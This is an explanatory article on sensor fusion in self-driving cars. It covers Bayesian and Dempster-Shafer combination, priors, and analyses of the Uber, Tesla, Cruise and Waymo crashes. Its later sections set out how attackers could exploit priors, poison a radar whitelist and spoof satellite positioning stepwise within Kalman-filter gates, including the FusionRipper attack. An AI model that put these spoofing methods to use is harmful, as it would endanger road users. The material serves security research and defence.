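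Counting the prior twice shifts the result in the opposite direction. Many detectors output the probability of an obstacle, which already includes a prior. If the radar's software outputs odds of 0.09 and the camera's outputs odds of 0.00005, multiplying them counts the prior odds of 1 to 999 twice, so the result is about a thousand times too low. Dividing by the prior odds once for each sensor after the first corrects this. *Predicting Semantic Map Representations from Images using Pyramid Occupancy Networks* (2020), which describes a method for building road maps from camera images, applies the correction in logarithmic form by subtracting the prior at every update.

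Sensors that don't share data can still make the same errors. Suppose the car also has a lidar, with the same error rates as the radar, and it reports the obstacle too. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the probability of an obstacle really is 29%. If half of each sensor's false returns come from a common cause, such as spray from a lorry, both sensors give a false return on about 0.5% of empty stretches instead of 0.01%. Their joint ratio is then about 160 instead of 8,100, and the probability is 0.8%, so the car should drive on even though two of its three sensors report an obstacle.

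If engineers know the common cause, they can measure each sensor's ratio separately for each condition. Two sensors that both deteriorate in fog may err independently once the calculation accounts for the fog. Venkatachalam and colleagues trained a network to estimate local conditions from the camera image and adjust each sensor's ratio. In simulated fog with 30 m visibility, average precision was 0.50 with the adjustment and 0.43 without it. They trained and tested the network at the same three fog densities, so the result does not show how well the adjustment works in real fog.

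Repeated readings are harder to handle because they may not be independent. Suppose the radar and the camera both update 30 times a second and the conflict persists. Each round of readings multiplies the odds by 90 × 0.051 = 4.6. If the software treats each round as independent, the probability passes 2% on the second round, which is enough to brake, and 99.9% within ten rounds. But if the radar is picking up a sign gantry, later rounds add almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay near 0.46%. Robot mapping software commonly caps the odds. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) gives a usual limit equivalent to a probability of 99.9955%, which is far too high to prevent this mistake.

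Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independence tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, though they usually rank cases correctly, so he recommends finding the decision threshold by experiment. This can correct for probabilities that are generally too extreme, but no threshold can separate a duplicated radar return from a genuine second report when both produce a probability of 29%.

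Measuring the dependence between sensor errors directly takes a lot of data, because joint errors are rare. If the radar and the camera err independently, they both miss an obstacle in only one of every 200,000 stretches, and engineers would need many such cases to estimate the rate. A vote can run without these figures, but nobody can tell how safe it is unless they are known.

### When the dependence is unknown

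For measurements such as position, engineers can use a rule called covariance intersection, which avoids overconfidence without knowing how the errors are related. Suppose two computers each estimate the distance to the van with a variance of 1 m². (Variance is the square of the typical error.) If the errors are independent, the usual formula 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ gives a combined variance P of 0.5 m². But if both computers used the same radar reading, combining them adds no information and the true variance is still 1 m². Covariance intersection gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

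1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

Here the result is 1 m² for any ω. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same pair of variances to show that the method reports no gain in precision when the correlation is unknown.

The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. For example, a radar might have a typical error of 0.3 m in distance and 3 m sideways, and a camera the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of 0.42 m in both directions. This is far better than either sensor alone, but assuming independence would give 0.30 m. If the errors are in fact independent, the extra 0.12 m of error is unnecessary. *State Estimation* (2026) says the method is this pessimistic because it treats all its inputs as fully correlated.

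*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) applies the method to drones that track obstacles at sea. The drones pass estimates to one another, so one drone's estimate may already contain another's observations. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a more efficient approach where possible, exchanging only the difference between each new measurement and its prediction, since these differences are closer to independent. Designers often know something about the correlation, but *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods that use this partial knowledge as still under active research.

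*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) points out that the guarantee against overconfidence holds only if each input's reported error is accurate. If one computer puts the van at 80 m and the other at 95 m, each with a variance of 1 m², combining the estimates with equal weights gives 87.5 m, still with a variance of 1 m². The software therefore has to check for a conflict before it combines the estimates.

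A similar rule for yes-or-no reports raises each likelihood ratio to a weight, with the weights adding up to one. A duplicated radar report then correctly counts only once, as √90 × √90 = 90. But an independent lidar report also adds nothing. If the camera reports nothing, the probability stays at 0.46% instead of rising to 29%, and the car drives on when it should brake.

### Leaving room for ignorance

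A probability of 50% can mean either that no sensor has observed a place or that two sensors disagree about it. Dempster-Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, represents these cases differently. Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities, including the set "either", which represents ignorance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the radar puts 0.8 on "obstacle" and 0.2 on "either", and the camera puts 0.7 on "empty" and 0.3 on "either". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

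- obstacle: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- empty: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- either: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- nothing in common: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The last figure is the conflict, K. The rule discards it and divides the others by 1 − K = 0.44, which gives 0.545 for an obstacle, 0.318 for an empty road and 0.136 for either. The probability of an obstacle is between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on how much of the "either" mass is assigned to an obstacle.

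These figures are much higher than 0.46%, largely because none of the masses reflects how rare obstacles are. Adding the prior as a third source, with 0.001 on "obstacle" and 0.999 on "empty", lowers the probability to 0.15%. A designer can leave out the prior under this theory, but the car will then brake far too often.

### Two doctors and a tumour

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to the step that discards the conflict. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their values for it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dempster's rule discards the remaining 0.99 as conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, so the tumour becomes certain although both doctors thought it unlikely. The same would happen if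 each doctor assigned one in a million to the tumour.

Shafer replied that the answer is correct if both doctors are perfectly reliable. The first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same result when all three diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, so switching to it does not avoid the problem. If one sensor's model assigns zero probability to something, the combined probability is also zero, whatever the other sensors report.

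For doctors who are not perfectly reliable, Shafer recommends discounting, which moves part of each doctor's mass to "any of the three". *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) finds that discounts of 1% and 2% completely change the answer in a similar example. Applied to the figures above, the same discounts reduce the tumour from certainty to 32%, behind meningitis at 45%. This sensitivity is a weakness, since few engineers could say whether a sensor deserves a discount of 0.1% or 2%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory establishes in advance when the rule's result can be trusted.

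Another defence, which R Project's *Zadeh Example* credits to Rolf Haenni, is that Zadeh set up the problem badly. Each doctor considered only two diseases, so a zero for the third may mean that the doctor never considered it rather than ruled it out. A reworked model, with a separate list of diseases for each doctor, makes "meningitis or concussion" about 50 times as plausible as a tumour. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. Haenni's distinction is still useful for vehicles. A detector trained only on cars and pedestrians has no information about fallen trees, and its software should not report that as a zero.

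*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) proposes restricting the rule to sources that could both be right about the same set of cases. The doctors fail this test, and so do the radar and camera above, because if 80% of cases contain an obstacle, the road cannot be empty in 70% of them. The restriction would therefore exclude many of the conflicts that a vehicle most needs to resolve.

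Other researchers use rules that keep the multiplication but treat the conflict differently. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several of these rules on Zadeh's example. Dezert, Tchamova and Han give the figures for one such rule, PCR6, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*.

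| Rule | Where the conflicting 0.99 goes | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | nowhere; the rest is scaled up | 1 | none |
| Smets | the empty set, "none of these" | 0.01 | 0.99 on "none of these" |
| Yager | "any of the three" | 0.01 | 0.99 on "any of the three" |
| Dubois-Prade | "one or the other" of each conflicting pair | 0.01 | 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.09 on each other pair |
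| PCR6 | back to the conflicting diagnoses, in proportion | 0.028 | 0.486 each on meningitis and concussion |

Dezert and colleagues also tested Dempster's rule on an electrical circuit in which two branches send current to three lamps in the doctors' proportions. Currents from the two branches add up, so with both on, the circuit was bound to produce an average, with shares of 45%, 45% and 10%. The researchers conclude that the rule contradicts physical fusion, but the circuit gives no reason to think that evidence should combine in the same way.

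With only two possibilities, obstacle and empty road, the Yager and Dubois-Prade rules are identical. For the radar and camera above, both assign 0.24 to "obstacle", 0.14 to "empty" and 0.62 to "either". This describes the disagreement more accurately than Dempster's 0.545, but to decide whether to brake, the car still needs a prior and a measure of how bad each mistake would be.

The choice between Bayes and Dempster may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Berlenko and Krinkin compared the two on maps of indoor spaces built from lidar readings, after adjusting the sensor models so that a single reading had the same effect under both rules. The results differed by only 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1, and which rule did better depended on how they matched the models. A route planner produced functionally identical routes from both maps. In an earlier comparison without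 matching, Dempster's rule had a 12% advantage in the sharpness of map boundaries, but Bayes had a 22% advantage once the models were matched.

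## Setting the priors and finding out when they are wrong

The car in the running example kept driving despite a radar return at 80 m because its engineers had assumed that one in 1,000 stretches of road has an obstacle and that the camera misses 5% of obstacles. If either number is wrong, the opposite decision can be correct for the same two readings.

### What a system assumes in advance

The prior odds depend on how common a hazard is at a particular place. A stopped car is rare on an open motorway and common just behind a traffic queue. The likelihood ratios depend on how reliable each sensor is in the present conditions. A camera that detects nothing provides much weaker evidence at night than at noon.

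A system also makes assumptions about how each class of object moves, for example that vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians use crossings. The car uses these assumptions to predict whether an object it has detected will be in its way a few seconds later. A map adds assumptions about the place, such as where the kerbs and sign gantries are and which ground is safe to drive on.

### How far a wrong prior moves the answer

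Suppose the car is approaching a queue, where one stretch in 50 contains a stopped vehicle. (The figures here are illustrative, as before.) The prior odds rise from 1/999 to 1/49. With the radar's ratio of 90 and the camera's ratio of 0.051, the odds of an obstacle are

(1/49) × 90 × 0.051 ≈ 0.094,

which is a probability of 8.6%. The threshold for braking was about 1%, so the car should brake. If its software still assumes 1 in 1,000, it computes 0.46% and drives on.

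Now suppose the prior of 1 in 1,000 is right, but it is night and the camera misses half of all obstacles. The ratio for no camera detection is 0.5/0.98 = 0.51, and the probability of an obstacle is 4.4%. The car should brake here too, but a system that assumes a 5% miss rate still computes 0.46%. An average miss rate can hide this error. If a tenth of all driving happens at night, a camera that misses half of all obstacles in the dark and none by day has an overall miss rate of 5%.

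Engineers can look for such weak points by repeating the calculation with other values. The table gives the probability of an obstacle when the radar reports one and the camera does not.

| Stretches with an obstacle | Camera misses 5% | Camera misses 20% | Camera misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.46% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.3% | 8.4% | 19% |
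| 1 in 50 | 8.6% | 27% | 48% |

Starting from the original figures, the decision changes if obstacles are more common than about 1 in 460, or if the camera misses more than about 11% of them. Engineers therefore need to know the miss rate only well enough to distinguish 5% from 15%. A sensitivity table doesn't show which of its cells matches the car's actual conditions. It also becomes unmanageable as the number of quantities grows, since five values for each of six quantities make 15,625 combinations.

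Underestimating a hazard and overestimating it do different amounts of harm. In a million stretches near queues, the radar detects about 900 real obstacles that the camera misses, and the same conflict occurs on about 9,600 empty stretches. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, driving on at every conflict does as much harm as 90,000 needless stops, while braking causes 9,600. The opposite mistake is to assume the 1 in 50 prior on ordinary road and so brake at every conflict there. By the earlier count, this causes 9,790 needless stops, while driving on does as much harm as 4,500. Per stretch, underestimating the hazard near a queue is about 15 times as harmful as overestimating it on ordinary road. But a car drives along far more ordinary road than queue ends, so using the higher prior everywhere could still do more harm overall.

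### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software classified each object and then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no set goal either, and the software could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians while it measured their speed. Whenever an object's classification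 changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
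| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was more than 100 m away. With the brakes fully applied, at its limit of 7 m/s², the car could stop from 45 mph in about 30 m. Her sideways movement was evidence against every path the software predicted, but the software discarded that evidence each time it reclassified her.

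The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact, but another assumption delayed its response. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they programmed the car to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. By then, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

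Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which should have been enough to estimate how often people crossed mid-block there. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this error, but weak evidence that the software can handle other behaviour the engineers had not thought of.

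### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and had set it to 74 mph. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the system and estimated in its *ODI Resume* (2017) that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, but the car neither braked nor gave a warning.

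The emergency braking system required the camera and the radar to agree before braking. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends, and the radar was set up to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. These assumptions suited the rear-end collisions the system was built to prevent, but neither fitted the side of a crossing trailer. Requiring agreement also amounts to assigning a likelihood ratio of zero when the camera detects no vehicle, so no radar return, however strong, could then make the car brake.

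NHTSA found no defect. It asked a dozen carmakers, and none said their systems were designed to brake for crossing traffic. A Mercedes that the agency tested alongside a Tesla did not respond effectively to a crossing target either. The assumption was therefore common across the industry. The agency notes that designers chose such settings to avoid braking for false alarms.

It is unclear whether the radar detected the trailer. The NTSB's investigation found no record that the system had identified the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. A blog critical of Tesla, flyingpenguin's *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*, quotes a press report that Tesla's engineers had two theories. In one, the camera and radar both missed the trailer. In the other, the camera missed it and the software dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly from an overpass or a sign.

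Four months after the crash, Tesla announced that its cars would be able to brake on radar alone. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) explains why this is difficult. Where a road rises towards an overhead sign or dips under a bridge, the sign or bridge appears directly ahead, and satellite positioning does not measure height accurately enough to show that the car will pass underneath. Tesla's solution was a "geocoded whitelist", a list of places where radar returns are harmless. Its cars would record stationary radar objects and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to the list. Fortune (2016) also reported the plan.

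The list did not exist at the time of the Williston crash, so it can't have caused it. According to Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla’s Autopilot 8.0*, Musk said Tesla had not been confident it could handle the radar's false alarms, and that he believed the update would have saved the driver. That would depend on whether the radar detected the trailer.

In the running example, such a list lowers the radar's likelihood ratio. Nearly every pass under a gantry produces a return whether or not there is an obstacle, so the ratio falls from 90 to about 1. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the car then computes a 0.005% probability of an obstacle instead of 0.46%. This is reasonable for the gantry, but the car computes the same 0.005% if a lorry has broken down underneath it and the camera misses the lorry. The earlier cars' safe passes show that the gantry is harmless, but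 they are much weaker evidence that nothing will ever stop there.

Tesla planned to start with mild braking and use full force only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. This high threshold suggests that avoiding false alarms weighed heavily in the design. As a simple decision threshold, it would imply that a needless stop is about 10,000 times as bad as a miss, but that reading is too literal because the car would brake gently at lower certainty and the driver was still responsible.

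In March 2019, another Tesla using partial automation drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020). The two crashes look alike, but the resemblance alone does not establish that the same assumption failed in both.

### A bus whose front was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had seen both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front, and the bus slowed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph and calls the bus's behaviour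 "reasonable and predictable".

A prediction can outweigh a direct measurement if the software is too confident in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the software last saw the front section moving at 5 m/s and still treats this speed as accurate to within 0.2 m/s two seconds later. It measures the rear section at 2 m/s with a typical error of 0.5 m/s. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives a combined speed of 4.6 m/s, so the car hardly reacts. But a bus can brake a lot in two seconds. If the software lets its uncertainty about the hidden front section's speed grow to 2 m/s, the combined speed is 2.2 m/s, close to the measured speed of the rear section.

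Uber's software discarded an object's history too quickly, and Cruise's relied on it for too long. Keeping the history while steadily reducing confidence in it would address both problems. Choosing the rate is hard, because if confidence falls too fast, the car brakes for every vehicle that briefly disappears behind another.

Cruise had introduced the faulty prediction in a software release ten weeks earlier, and it affected all 300 of the company's systems. Cruise replaced the software across the fleet two days after the crash. An error in a shared prior can put a whole fleet at risk, but the company can also correct it in every vehicle at once.

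### A pole on ground the map marked as driveable

Waymo argues that detailed maps help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and that they let the onboard computer focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. It says it updates its maps continuously and that they help it offer a fully driverless service from a customer's first trip. These advantages are plausible, but they are the company's own claims, without a comparison of the same cars driving with and without maps.

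A Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. There were no passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
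- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The software had detected the pole, so the error was not in detection. The damage score apparently estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs something like this so that it doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. But if the software rates hitting an object as less bad than stopping or steering around it, the car will drive into the object even when the detection is certain.

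The map should also have counted as one fallible source among several. Suppose a map is wrong about one in 1,000 places it marks as driveable, and a radar and a camera with the illustrative error rates used above both report an obstacle at a place marked driveable. The probability of an obstacle is then 81%, but software that treats the map as certain would calculate it as zero.

*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven safely down the middle of the alley, and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over to a spot the map presented as safe. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. This may be partly because a test reveals the fault only if all four conditions are present. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so that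 a future mistake in one would not necessarily cause a collision.

### Why a system cannot do without priors

Wrong priors contributed to all these crashes, but a system that drops its explicit prior and relies on the sensors alone still assumes one implicitly. Treating "obstacle" and "empty road" as equally likely means assuming that half of all stretches of motorway are blocked. In the running example, this prior makes the probability of an obstacle 82%, so the car brakes for every conflict between radar and camera. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000, the car makes about 218 needless stops for each real obstacle.

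Equal probabilities also depend on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the list is "stopped vehicle", "pedestrian", "debris" and "empty road", equal shares give a 75% prior for an obstacle, and the same readings now give a 93% probability of one, although the road has not changed.

Uber's "other" class was a similar attempt to avoid guessing. The engineers assigned no goal to objects the software couldn't classify, so in practice it predicted that those objects would stand still, which was a strong assumption to make about a person walking across a road.

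Waymo prefers large models that learn from data over what it calls "brittle human priors". Data can correct an engineer's bad guess, but a model trained on recorded driving also learns how often things happened in those recordings. The camera software in the Williston Tesla worked from a large dataset, but that dataset had trained it to recognize vehicles by their rear ends.

### What the remedies cost

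The most direct remedy is to use different priors for different conditions. The car then has to recognise the conditions, but it doesn't have to be certain of them. If the chance that a queue is ahead is 20%, the right prior is the weighted average, 0.2 × 1/50 + 0.8 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 210. This gives a probability of 2.2% in the running example, so the car should brake. Even a 6% to 7% chance of a queue is enough to justify braking.

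The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 recorded obstacles. At one obstacle per 1,000 stretches, that means 100,000 stretches for each combination of road, weather and light. Rare combinations, such as fog at night on a rural motorway, may never reach that number, so engineers have to use estimates from similar conditions.

Engineers can also set a minimum, or floor, for small probabilities, so that the software never starts from zero, which no evidence can raise. If a path starts at a floor of 1 in 10,000, six independent readings that each favour it by five to one make it more likely than not. With a floor of one in a million, it takes nine. Consecutive readings of the same object are only partly independent, so the real number is higher. If the floor is too high, the car brakes too often. In the running example, a floor above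 about 1 in 460 for obstacles would make the car brake at every conflict between radar and camera. Small floors also add up. For example, 20 unlikely paths with a floor of 1 in 1,000 each have a total probability of 2%.

Logging every case where the sensors and the prior disagree can reveal a wrong prior before it causes a crash. If the illustrative figures are right, about 5 of every 1,000 conflicts in which only the radar reports an obstacle turn out to be real. With the night camera, which misses half of all obstacles, about 44 would be real. A thousand logged conflicts are therefore enough to expose the error, provided that later images or human reviewers can establish what was there. The log omits obstacles that both sensors miss, so it is less complete when the sensors are worse. In a million stretches, it would omit 5 obstacles with the assumed camera and 50 with the night camera.

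A separate system with different assumptions can catch some of the main system's errors. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB describes a simulation in which Volvo assumed ideal sensors and tested 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the simulation, Volvo's braking avoided the Tempe collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

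Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. After the crash they solved both problems and left Volvo's system on. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a false alarm is less likely and less dangerous than at 45 mph.

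### Places an attacker can choose or create

A prior based on ordinary traffic estimates how often events happen when nobody causes them deliberately, and an attacker can choose a place where that estimate is badly wrong. For example, someone who can hide an obstacle from the camera gains most where the software has learned to ignore the radar. Under the listed gantry, the car computes a 0.005% probability of an obstacle, about 200 times below its braking threshold, so it does not brake even though the radar is working correctly.

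An attacker who wants the car to brake for a phantom object would choose the opposite kind of place, where the prior is high. On an open motorway, a false radar return alone gives a 0.46% probability of an object, so the attacker would have to deceive the camera too. Near a queue, the same false return gives 8.6%, and the car brakes. At night, a system that correctly accounts for its weak camera computes 4.4% and also brakes. Better priors therefore prevent more real collisions but also create places where an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor. Ignoring the radar in those places would remove that opportunity, but the car would again miss real objects.

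An attacker might also create the wrong prior. Under the rule Tesla described, a location joins the list once several cars have driven safely past a radar object there. An attacker could meet that condition by keeping a harmless reflection in place, and the fleet would then disregard radar returns from that spot. Requiring safe passes by many cars over several weeks would make this harder, but cars would keep braking needlessly at each new gantry until it qualified. Maps likewise become wrong when an attacker or a road crew changes the road after the survey.

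The list is safer if it records each harmless object's normal radar return. In *Upgrading Autopilot*, a discussion on a Tesla owners' forum, one contributor speculated that the car could detect a new object at a listed location because the return would be stronger than usual, but added that a small object might fall within normal variation. In the running example, the software could give the radar a ratio of 1 only while the return matches the stored one in strength and distance, and go back to 90 otherwise. The match has to be loose enough to allow for rain and for differences between cars' radars, and an attacker can hide an object within that allowance.

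## Cross-checking position sensors against slow manipulation

A car must know where it is to use a map or a list of places where radar returns are harmless. A driverless taxi has to know its position to within centimetres, because an error of half a metre can put it across a lane line. Such cars combine satellite fixes with inertial sensors and lidar matching, which compares the current laser scan with scans stored in the map. The car's software tests each reading before using it, but the test has to tolerate normal errors. An attacker who keeps false readings within that tolerance can shift the position estimate a little at a time.

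### Predict, compare, correct

Most of these systems use a Kalman filter, which stores an estimate of the position together with its uncertainty. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted 18 papers on position fusion at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used one. The filter repeats three steps. For a single coordinate, such as the car's sideways position on the road, they are:

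- Predict: the software moves the estimate x by the motion that the inertial sensors measured, and increases its variance P because those sensors drift.
- Compare: a satellite or lidar reading z arrives, with error variance R. The software computes the innovation, ν = z − x, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction. With normal errors only, the innovation varies around zero with variance S = P + R.
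- Correct: the software adds a fraction of the innovation to the estimate, so that x becomes x + Kν. The fraction K = P/(P + R) is the gain. The variance falls to (1 − K)P.

A reading therefore has more influence when the prediction is uncertain or the reading is precise. A full filter also estimates speed and orientation and uses matrices in place of P and R, but the steps are the same.

Before the correction, the software checks whether the innovation ν is plausible by computing ν²/S, which Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring for each sensor. If the errors are normally distributed, this ratio follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the share of genuine readings that exceed any limit. A common limit is 3.841, which genuine readings exceed 5% of the time. It corresponds to a gate of 1.96 standard deviations (1.96√S). A three-sigma gate corresponds to a limit of 9 and rejects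 only 0.27% of genuine readings. The software discards a reading outside the gate or gives it less weight.

### A false position that passes every test

Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 0.3 m and a satellite fix has a typical error of 0.4 m. The normal spread of the innovation is then √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 m, so a three-sigma gate extends 1.5 m to each side. The gain is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

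An attacker now spoofs the receiver so that each fix lies 1.4 m to the right of the prediction. Every fix passes the test and moves the estimate by 0.36 × 1.4 = 0.5 m. After five fixes, the estimate is 2.5 m too far to the right if no other sensor corrects it. A car that steers by this estimate moves left to compensate.

The attack works only if the false position keeps moving ahead of the estimate. In the example, the false position is 1.4 m from the car's true position at the first fix and 3.4 m at the fifth. If the attacker left it at 1.4 m, the innovation would shrink with each correction, and the estimate would never be more than 1.4 m off.

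The gate can also preserve the error after the attack stops. The next genuine fix lies 2.5 m from the estimate, outside the 1.5 m gate, so the software rejects it. Without corrections, the filter's uncertainty grows and the gate slowly widens. If the inertial sensors add uncertainty at a rate that keeps the prediction error at 0.3 m in normal operation, the software rejects about 15 genuine fixes in a row before it accepts one.

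### What a satellite receiver can check by itself

A receiver can test its signals before they reach the filter if it has at least five satellites. It needs only four to compute a position, but four measurements will normally fit some position exactly, even if one of them is wrong. If the position computed from four satellites is 60 m closer to the fifth than the receiver measured (again an illustrative figure), at least one of the five signals must be wrong. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and look for the set of five that fits. Engineers call these checks receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

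RAIM works well against one faulty satellite but fails against a spoofer that imitates all the satellites consistently, because the false signals agree on a false position. Adding more of these measurements does not help, since the spoofer causes the error in all of them.

Receivers can look for other signs of spoofing. False signals are often stronger than real ones, and signals from a single ground transmitter all arrive from the same direction, which a receiver with several antennas can measure. Receivers in different places can also compare their results. According to Shen, Won and colleagues, advanced spoofers can get around some of these checks, and comparing receivers suits only certain users, such as aircraft. Cryptographic signatures would stop an attacker from inventing a satellite signal, but the attacker could still record a genuine one and rebroadcast it.

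### FusionRipper

Engineers commonly regarded sensor fusion as a practical defence against satellite spoofing, since lidar matching should correct a false satellite position. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this on the positioning software of Apollo, the driving system the Chinese company Baidu uses in its driverless taxis. Baidu had measured the software's error on real roads at 5.4 cm.

The researchers first tested how far false satellite fixes could move the position estimate within ten seconds. Using a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, they searched possible offsets at each fix for the one that moved the estimate furthest. Fusion usually made spoofing harder. In 76% of the ten-second windows, the estimate moved less than 0.9 m, which is about the distance that takes a car off a local road. The first false fix could move the estimate by only 6 cm, and five lidar readings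 pulled it back before the next fix arrived.

But in 14% of the windows the estimate moved more than 2 m, and the error grew exponentially. Once the false fixes had moved the estimate far enough, the correct lidar readings fell outside the gate meant to filter out bad readings, so the software rejected them as outliers. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

Take-over happened mainly when the filter was already uncertain or when the lidar matching reported a large uncertainty. Bad weather and outdated maps make lidar matching less reliable, and the filter then relies more on satellite positioning. In the illustrative figures above, doubling the prediction error from 0.3 m to 0.6 m raises the gain from 0.36 to 0.69 and widens the gate from 1.5 m to 2.2 m, so the largest shift that one fix can cause rises from 0.54 m to 1.5 m. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the researchers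 could never move Apollo's estimate by more than 7.6 cm, so tests with clean data would have missed the weakness.

An attacker outside the car cannot see the filter's uncertainty, but can infer it from how the car moves. FusionRipper, the researchers' attack, has two stages. The attacker, in a following vehicle, first applies a small, constant offset and waits. If the car starts to drift within its lane, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly.

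The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, starting an attempt at every satellite fix and giving each one two minutes. An attempt succeeded if the position estimate moved far enough to put the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. With the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts succeeded for leaving the road and about 91% for the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Sunnyvale drive, the full attack succeeded in 98% of off-road attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone, 10% for the growing offset alone and 4% for random offsets, so most of the success came from waiting for the right moment.

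The researchers inserted false position fixes into recorded data and ran Apollo's software on the result; they did not spoof a moving car. For five of the six drives they had no suitable lidar map, so they assumed that lidar matching always returned the true position, which should make the attack harder. When they added the car's steering response to the Sunnyvale data, the attack's success rate fell only slightly, to 97% and 94%. In two driving-simulator scenarios, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier and a stop sign.

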